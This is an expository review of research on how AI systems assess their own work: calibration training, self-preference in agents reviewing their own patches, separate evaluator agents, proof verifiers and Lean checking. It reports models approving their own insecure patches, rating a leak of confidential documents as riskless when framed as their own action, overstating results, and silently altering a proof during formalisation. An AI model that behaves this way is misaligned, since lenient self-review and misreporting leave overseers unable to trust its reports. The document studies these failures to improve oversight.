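This is never negative for an overconfident model, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance of $R$. The conflict therefore arises from training towards a fixed accuracy target, and does not show that accuracy and calibration are incompatible in general. RLCR's penalty depends on whether each response is right, not on a fixed target. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 for a wrong response and only 0.01 for a right one, which favours the right response.

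### DCPO: separate rewards within one response

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), which keeps one model but gives the answer and the confidence different rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. It does this eight times for each problem.
2. A program checks the answers. The reasoning and answer in each response earn 1 or 0, as in ordinary RLVR.
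3. The confidence earns a reward that falls with its distance from a target. The target is halfway between the share of right answers in the group and the response's own result.
4. The algorithm standardises each reward within the group and applies it only to its own part of the text. This *masking* prevents a poor confidence figure from directly discouraging the reasoning before it.

If six of the eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75. The target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one, so a wrong response with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets a confidence reward of −0.525. Including the group's accuracy makes the target steadier than a single result would, and the response's own result trains the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

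DCPO uses the unsquared distance to the target. Tan and colleagues point out that this kind of reward does not guarantee honest confidence. In the example, suppose the model cannot tell which six answers are right. Its average distance from the targets is 0.125 if it always states 0.875, but 0.1875 if it always states the honest 0.75, so the reward favours some overconfidence in this case.

On the five mathematics test sets, DCPO reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy after DCPO was 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO and 56.5% for RLCR. RLCR's ECE was 0.139, so DCPO's advantage over it is mainly in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed DCPO's separation of rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is stronger evidence for separate rewards than the comparison with RLCR, because RLCR also uses a different target and penalty.

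The comparison with GRPO depends partly on the prompt. The GRPO model answered 60.4% of the questions correctly when asked only for an answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The RLCR model always has to state its confidence, and its accuracy was only 0.9 points below that 57.4%. Some of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from having to state confidence, which the GRPO model had not been trained to do.

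### Retests in 2026

Three other teams trained Qwen3-8B with both methods on the same collection of mathematics problems: Ni, Bi and colleagues (*Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, 2026); Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026); and Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). The table compares their results with the original ones. "Ordinary" means training for correctness alone, and every ECE is calculated from stated confidence.

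| Team | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: DCPO | ECE: ordinary | ECE: RLCR | ECE: DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ni and colleagues | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% | 0.339 | 0.105 | 0.139 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |

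The teams used different test sets and training settings, so results are comparable only within a row. RLCR's effect on accuracy ranges from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 1.1. DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in three of the four comparisons but had lower ECE in only two. Its accuracy still fell by five points in Ni and colleagues' experiment. Separate rewards seem to protect accuracy somewhat, but the loss they are meant to prevent does not always occur.

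The size of the trade-off may depend on the length of training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under RLCR peaked at around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score continued to improve, so a developer who stopped at the peak would see less of a trade-off than one who continued.

Wang and colleagues attribute poor calibration to the high confidence scores that models give before training. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores a model writes, so it has few chances to reinforce low ones. Even after RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

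The remedy is a short training stage before reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. The model learns to state low confidence after its own wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning that led to them. With this stage added, RLCR's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2% and its ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, so accuracy and calibration did not conflict here.

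Fan and colleagues connected the two roles more closely and improved both. Their model expresses confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which can be any value between 0 and 1. Training gives more weight to responses where confidence and result disagree, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. In a single training run, this weighting raised mathematics accuracy from 72.1% to 75.3% and lowered the ECE from 0.122 to 0.094. The confidence estimate made training on the answer more effective, whereas DCPO's masking prevents the confidence reward from influencing the answer.

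Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Before Answering* that a model trained for confidence after it has learned to answer may improve its score by refusing or giving evasive answers. They train both abilities at once, with separate rewards, and have the model state its confidence before it answers. An application can then pass a question on after about ten tokens, without generating a long response. However, the stated confidence describes the model's chance of success on the question, so it cannot account for a mistake in the response that follows.

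DCPO's masking controls which words each reward acts on, but both rewards still change the same weights. Ni and colleagues argue that the rewards can therefore still interfere with each other. Their method trains the model for correctness alone and uses the responses from that training to teach a probe, a small separate network, to predict whether each response is right. The probe cannot affect the model's answers, so accuracy stays at 63.8%. Its ECE was 0.096 and its AUROC was 0.896, compared with an AUROC of 0.857 for RLCR and 0.831 for DCPO. On factual questions, which none of the three had trained on, its AUROC was 0.726, compared with 0.666 for RLCR and 0.624 for DCPO.

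The small network also benefits from the model's early mistakes, which become rarer as training proceeds. When Ni and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on the finished model's responses, its AUROC on factual questions was 0.667. However, training a separate network does not correct the confidence that the model states to users.

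## Agents that review their own work

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Its output is usually a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the patch, and having the agent review it takes the least extra effort and computation. The user only has to ask a follow-up question, and the model can reuse the computations stored from the conversation. The assessor then has the same weights as the actor and has everything the actor wrote in its context. Training a model to state its confidence changes those weights, but developers can also keep the weights and change only the context in which the review takes place.

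### Self-preference

The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own daily work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. Graders apply the same requirements they would to an employee, so a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models also fell short of the standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

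The models may simply have a different idea of good work. In the October tests, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean one. A model that considers the cluttered chart better would prefer it no matter who made it. Models also misjudge their own work when they aren't comparing it to anyone else's. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-designed training method and overstated their results.

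*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own output. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models score summaries from 1 to 5 and compared each model's scores for its own summaries with its scores for those from other sources. They also linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that this link is only a correlation and lists other explanations. The model's own summaries may be better, or it may favour them because they are familiar. A preference for a certain style may also shape both how the model writes and how it scores.

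Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure how much models favour their own answers over others of similar quality. Two separate models scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions. The researchers then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer from these pairs, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that did not include its own answers. More capable models were often no fairer than weaker ones, and some that reliably distinguished good answers from bad ones still strongly favoured their own. Having judges compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

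However, the two scoring models' ratings differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for "equal" quality. The paired answers are also still different texts, so a judge's bias toward its own style can affect the result.

### One action in three positions

Khullar and colleagues avoided both problems by having a model rate the same action in different positions:

- **Same turn:** the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply.
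- **Later turn:** the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** a new conversation begins, and the user's message contains the task and the patch, described as a proposed solution.

*Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the first two positions than in the third. For a patch *i*, the size of the bias is

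$$\Delta(i)=r_{\text{own}}(i)-r_{\text{fresh}}(i),$$

where *r* is the model's rating of the patch's correctness. Suppose a patch deserves a 4, and GPT-5's taste for its own style adds one point wherever the patch appears. If GPT-5 rates it 5 in a fresh context and 7 in a later turn, the difference of two points cannot come from style or quality, because the patch is the same. The subtraction also removes the extra point for style, so this method measures self-attribution bias but not self-preference.

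The researchers also varied who had actually produced the action by inserting another model's patch into the conversation as if the rating model had written it. This shows whether the bias depends only on the patch's position in the conversation or also on who wrote it.

The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several kinds of task. For correctness, it used real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each project's own tests determined whether a patch worked.

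To study risk, they planted comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as running system commands insecurely. They kept only patches in which the model had followed these comments and the code contained a vulnerability. Every patch in this test therefore deserved a warning, so the results measure failures of review separately from how often the models followed the planted comments.

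Two more tests covered actions on a computer. One used 200 prepared situations, half of which included phishing or scam emails. In the other, a model managed a company's email while facing the threat of being replaced, and it could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### How the ratings changed

In a fresh context, GPT-5's ratings separated its own working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated a patch in the same turn it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation. It fell because ratings rose more for failing patches, which a review most needs to catch, than for working ones. An equal rise in all ratings would have left the AUROC unchanged.

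In one test with planted instructions, models were five times as likely to approve the insecure patches when the conversation presented the patches as the models' own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The computer-use comparison is less well controlled than the one with patches, because the model rated a hypothetical action in the fresh context and an action it had apparently already taken in the other positions.

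Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across these conditions. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a similar result for 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex showed no meaningful preference for code labelled as coming from their own company, and both rated code labelled "human" slightly higher. Deleting "you wrote this" from a review prompt is therefore unlikely to help much if the patch is still in the model's own turn.

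More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before judging the risk of code. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced itself.

The bias was usually much weaker when the rated patch came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turn. Position alone therefore did not fully explain the bias in the coding tests, and the models apparently recognised their own work. Khullar and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

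Developers can easily miss an agent's tendency to overrate its own failing code, because they often test a reviewer on a fixed collection of code from other models or people. Suppose failing patches in the test are rated 2 to 4 and working ones 7 to 9, so a developer might block everything below 5. If the agent later reviews its own patches in the same conversation and rates the failing ones two points higher, many of them will pass. The ratings of working patches will look the same as in the test, so the developer can't detect the problem from them.

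Tests on work a model did not produce sometimes reveal the bias too. In the 200 prepared computer situations, ratings shifted noticeably even though the models had not produced the actions. For ethical essays that the models had not written, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points in a model's favour to 2.42 points against it. To find out how well an agent reviews its own work, a developer has to test it on work it has just produced.

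These experiments used only short conversations, not long sessions in which an agent may have defended an approach several times before reviewing it. The researchers were also limited in how far they could study serious misbehaviour that arises naturally. Still, the results are relevant to a concern in AI safety research that a model might deliberately overlook harmful actions by another copy of itself. Self-attribution bias can lead a model to overlook such actions unintentionally, so lenient self-review alone is weak evidence of intent.

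### Confidence in the assistant's answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect on stated confidence and called it "ownership bias". They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, either in the assistant's message or in the user's. The model then rated the answer through P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher the average confidence and the ECE were when the answer appeared in the assistant's message:

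| How the model gave its confidence | Confidence, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, six open models | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.076 | +0.098 | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.112 | +0.179 | +0.087 |
| Phrase | +0.268 | +0.222 | +0.261 | +0.113 |

Every model was more confident in the assistant's answers, the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce. The size of the effect varied widely. With percentages, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The wording of the question also differed slightly between versions ("your answer" or "the answer"), but stated authorship had only a weak effect in Khullar and colleagues' tests, which suggests that this mattered little.

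The two studies seem to disagree about whether the effect requires the model to have written the text itself. In the four-option questions, the model's confidence in an answer rose when the answer appeared in its own turn, even though it would not have chosen at least three of the options. In the coding tests, the effect often disappeared when another model had written the patch. One possible reason is that a patch contains many style choices that a model could recognise as not its own, while a letter such as "B" contains none.

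Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend placing the model's answer in a user message before asking for its confidence. This needs no training and reduces the overconfidence, but much of it remains. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's message and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's, depending on how the model gave its confidence. They also found that poor calibration came mainly from the additional training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and moving the answer can't undo the effects of that training.

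The models' confidence in right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily in both positions. The fall in AUROC in the coding experiment is stronger evidence that position affects how well a model tells good work from bad.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described a system that builds whole applications over several hours. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a person would have found it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no automatic test can settle whether a page looks good. Rajasekaran therefore divided the work between three agents, all running Claude:

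1. The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. The *generator* builds the application one feature at a time and checks its own work before handing it over.
3. The *evaluator* opens the running application in a browser, uses it as a customer would, and grades it for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the feature fails and the generator receives detailed criticism.

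Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it and the evaluator agree on what the finished feature must do, so the evaluator's standard does not depend on what the generator later builds. The agreement for a level editor contained 27 criteria.

The evaluator has the same weights as the generator and was not trained with a separate reward. However, it has different information and the authority to send work back. It also has better information than a reviewer that receives only the code in a fresh context. For example, it can click a button that looks correct in the code and find that the button does nothing.

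The separation was not enough on its own. Rajasekaran writes that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent". Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual situations. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from his own, and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds, its grading seemed reasonable to him, although it still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features.

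Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work. A developer can tell a separate evaluator to assume that bugs exist without changing how the generator builds. His report gives no error rates for either arrangement, so it does not show how large the difference was. His method also tuned the evaluator's prompt to one person's taste. In the design experiments, phrases such as "museum quality" in the grading criteria made the pages look more alike.

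He compared the full system with a single agent by asking each for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible at first, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The full system planned 16 features and produced a game that he could play, although his character overlapped with a platform, and a wall blocked his way. The full system cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

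The evaluator is only one possible reason for the better result, because the full system also had a planner, a much longer specification and far more computation. In the design experiments, even the first attempt, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, was better than one from a generator without special instructions, so the written criteria alone must have helped. Isolating the evaluator's effect would require giving the single agent the same specification and budget and letting it review its own work repeatedly.

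When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into separate features and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a test run, the system built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported that users could not move clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. It could not hear the music, so it was less useful for judging how songs sounded.

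This is an engineering report with few runs, and the person who designed the system also judged the results. It is good evidence that a separate evaluator can find serious defects that a generator leaves behind. But its advice to drop the evaluator on easier tasks is about application quality, where a missed bug usually means another round of work. That advice may not hold when a single mistake can delete data, as with the commands that Claude Code's permission check examines.

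### A new session with the same model

A model judges an action more leniently when the action appears in its own turn, and reviewing the action in a fresh context removes that leniency. This requires one more call to the same model and probably loses little, since the evidence that models have private knowledge of their errors is weak. But a reviewer also has to find the errors, and a fresh context helps much less with that.

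Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions. *Precision* is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, *recall* is the share of planted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two into one figure:

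| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but not significantly better than reviewing there once (p = 0.26). Song excluded one run because 92% of the problem descriptions in it appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the new session's advantage over a single review would have been significant. The new session came first in only one of the three runs. These data do not show that a new session finds more errors than a single review in the old one.

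This does not contradict Khullar and colleagues, whose models rated a finished action rather than searching for planted errors. A model in a new session may notice roughly the same problems as before and take them more seriously. A later experiment by Song with the same material is consistent with this. On average, a new-session and a same-session review by Claude had in common 59.9% of the planted errors that at least one of them found. For two same-session reviews, the figure was 61.8%, so changing the session hardly affected which errors Claude found. Claude's new-session reviews overlapped less with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 46.1%.

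Using a different model therefore helped in a way that starting a new session did not. In one run, two new-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed the other 65. Some or all of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair.

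## Mathematical proofs: trained verifiers, self-verification and formal checkers

Song knew which errors the reviews had missed because Song had planted them, but nobody has a list of the errors in a new mathematical proof. Checking the final result against an answer key helps little, because an invalid argument can reach the right result and many theorems have no numerical answer. The assessor therefore has to examine every step. It can be a *verifier*, which here means a language model that reads and scores a proof written in ordinary language, or a formal checker, which is a program that applies fixed rules to a proof written as code.

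### Training a verifier and checking its criticism

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, both writes and judges proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0.

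The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives the proof a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$. For example, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 gets half the full reward.

This reward ignores the list of faults, so the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct score of 0 because of an error that does not exist and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second assessor, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that the verifier receives no reward if the meta-verifier detects an invented fault. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate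 as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward against experts' verdicts in *AdvancedMathBench*. Their verifier rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs when trained on verdicts alone, and 72.1% when the reward also depended on the reasons it gave. It accepted about two thirds of valid proofs either way. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to a few of them, but it suggests that checking a verifier's reasons during training can also improve its verdicts.

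As DeepSeek's generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the scoring. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no fault held up in any analysis, it received a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but if the verifier missed a flaw every time, the flawed proof would be labelled correct in the next round's training data.

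### The generator's review of its own proof

The verifier's score for a proof is the proof generator's reward. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof in response to outside criticism, but it assessed its own proofs less strictly than the verifier did.

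This finding is reported without error rates, and the comparison does not isolate a cause. The verifier had been trained to judge proofs, but it also read each proof in a separate call, and models are more lenient towards work that appears in their own turn.

Their remedy was to reward honest self-assessment. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of it, and then its own score $s'$. The verifier scores the proof ($s$) and the quality of the analysis ($m$), both between 0 and 1. If the response has the right format, the reward is

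$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m.$$

The table shows the highest reward for each combination, which requires an *m* of 1:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the generator assesses it honestly and nothing if the generator claims it is fully correct. The generator has no reason to write bad proofs just to earn the reward for assessing them accurately, since a proof with a score of 0.5 earns at least 0.38 whatever the generator says about it.

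However, the reward does not encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose its proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. If *m* is 1 in every case, the self-assessment part of the reward averages 0.144 for a self-score of 1, 0.12 for 0.5 and 0.096 for 0, so the generator does best by claiming full correctness. A self-score of 1 may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong, unlike the numerical confidence that other methods reward separately.

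The generator also learns to match the verifier's scores, even when they are wrong. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that says the proof is correct can earn a reward of 1.00, while one that reports the flaw and scores the proof 0 earns at most 0.76.

### One model in separate calls

Each generator starts training from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines proof generation and verification. The final model does both. When it verifies a proof in a separate call, it receives the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, but not the reasoning that led to the proof. The generator and verifier then have the same weights but different information.

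For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and generates 64 analyses of each. In each round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. It then writes a revised proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 verification attempts or after 16 rounds.

Repetition catches flaws that the verifier notices only occasionally. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 attempts miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw, more attempts will not help. The rule also rejects some valid proofs. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only about 53% of valid proofs would pass.

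DeepSeek's mathematical experts graded the best proofs from this search. The system solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, and four problems and part of a fifth from the China Mathematical Olympiad 2024. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam 2024, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. These results are from 2025, and AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

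Two other results depend on the system's own verifier. The verifier graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems that DeepSeek had collected, but this comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2, which had been trained to satisfy that verifier. The generator also made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, and the verifier gave the proofs that the generator scored highest better grades than the generator's average proof. This shows that the generator can predict the verifier's grades, but only experts could confirm that it recognises valid proofs.

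### Writing proofs and judging them

If a model's ability to judge proofs grew along with its ability to write them, designers could simply use the best prover as the verifier. Kong and colleagues tested this with 888 proofs by language models, which experts had examined from beginning to end. They also had models write proofs of their own, and scored these with an automatic verifier. The table shows some of the results:

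| Model | Score for writing undergraduate-level proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

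Claude Opus 4.8 was far better at writing proofs than the small Intern model but accepted just as many flawed ones. Even GPT-5.5 often rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 99 had faulty reasoning or a broken structure, errors that were much less common in its own failed proofs. Avoiding a mistake when writing a proof appears to be a different skill from noticing it in an existing one.

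The two skills are still related. On 31 harder problems that appeared in both tests, the better provers rejected more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so they were stricter but not clearly better judges overall. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

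These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which the Intern model's repeated checks had disagreed.

They then trained the Intern model as a dedicated verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations and additional repaired proofs. On the 94 test proofs, it rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5. A model that is poor at writing proofs can therefore be good at assessing them. Part of the Intern model's advantage comes from training on the experts' standards, which GPT-5.5 had to infer from its instructions. Another part comes from accepting a proof only if the model approves it in all eight separate passes, which raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance rate for valid ones by only two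 percentage points.

### Lean as an assessor

Lean is a proof assistant introduced in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians rewrite their proofs as code that Lean can verify. Every proof must pass Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core that checks whether the code follows the rules of logic, regardless of how confident the proof sounds or who wrote it. The kernel has no weights or training reward, and it gives the same verdict each time it checks the same proof.

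When a formal checker verifies the proofs, an AI system can still do everything else. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's Astra model found the proofs and translated each one into Lean. Lean's kernel rejects any formal proof that contains a mistake. But the model also writes the formal statement of the theorem, and the kernel doesn't check whether that statement matches the intended theorem.

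In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

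None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. However, the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the formalised manuscripts are more reliable, because all three stem from one error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error would probably have occurred in one of those even if formalisation made no difference.

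A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main result. By Xena's count, 290 theorems in the release have Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code does not confirm the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only the label "checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

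### What the kernel takes for granted

A formal statement can differ from the intended one in small ways. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, although it cannot be proved.

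The more dangerous mistake is a formal statement that differs from the intended one but is true and easy to prove. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed such a statement from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that must equal zero, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, since the statement they received was true.

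An expert can spot such a trick in a few lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post suggests that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

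A formal proof also does not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a user who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken.

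Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding estimate in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger estimate has to check its proof in the paper.

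### Errors in the checker

A checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. He and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

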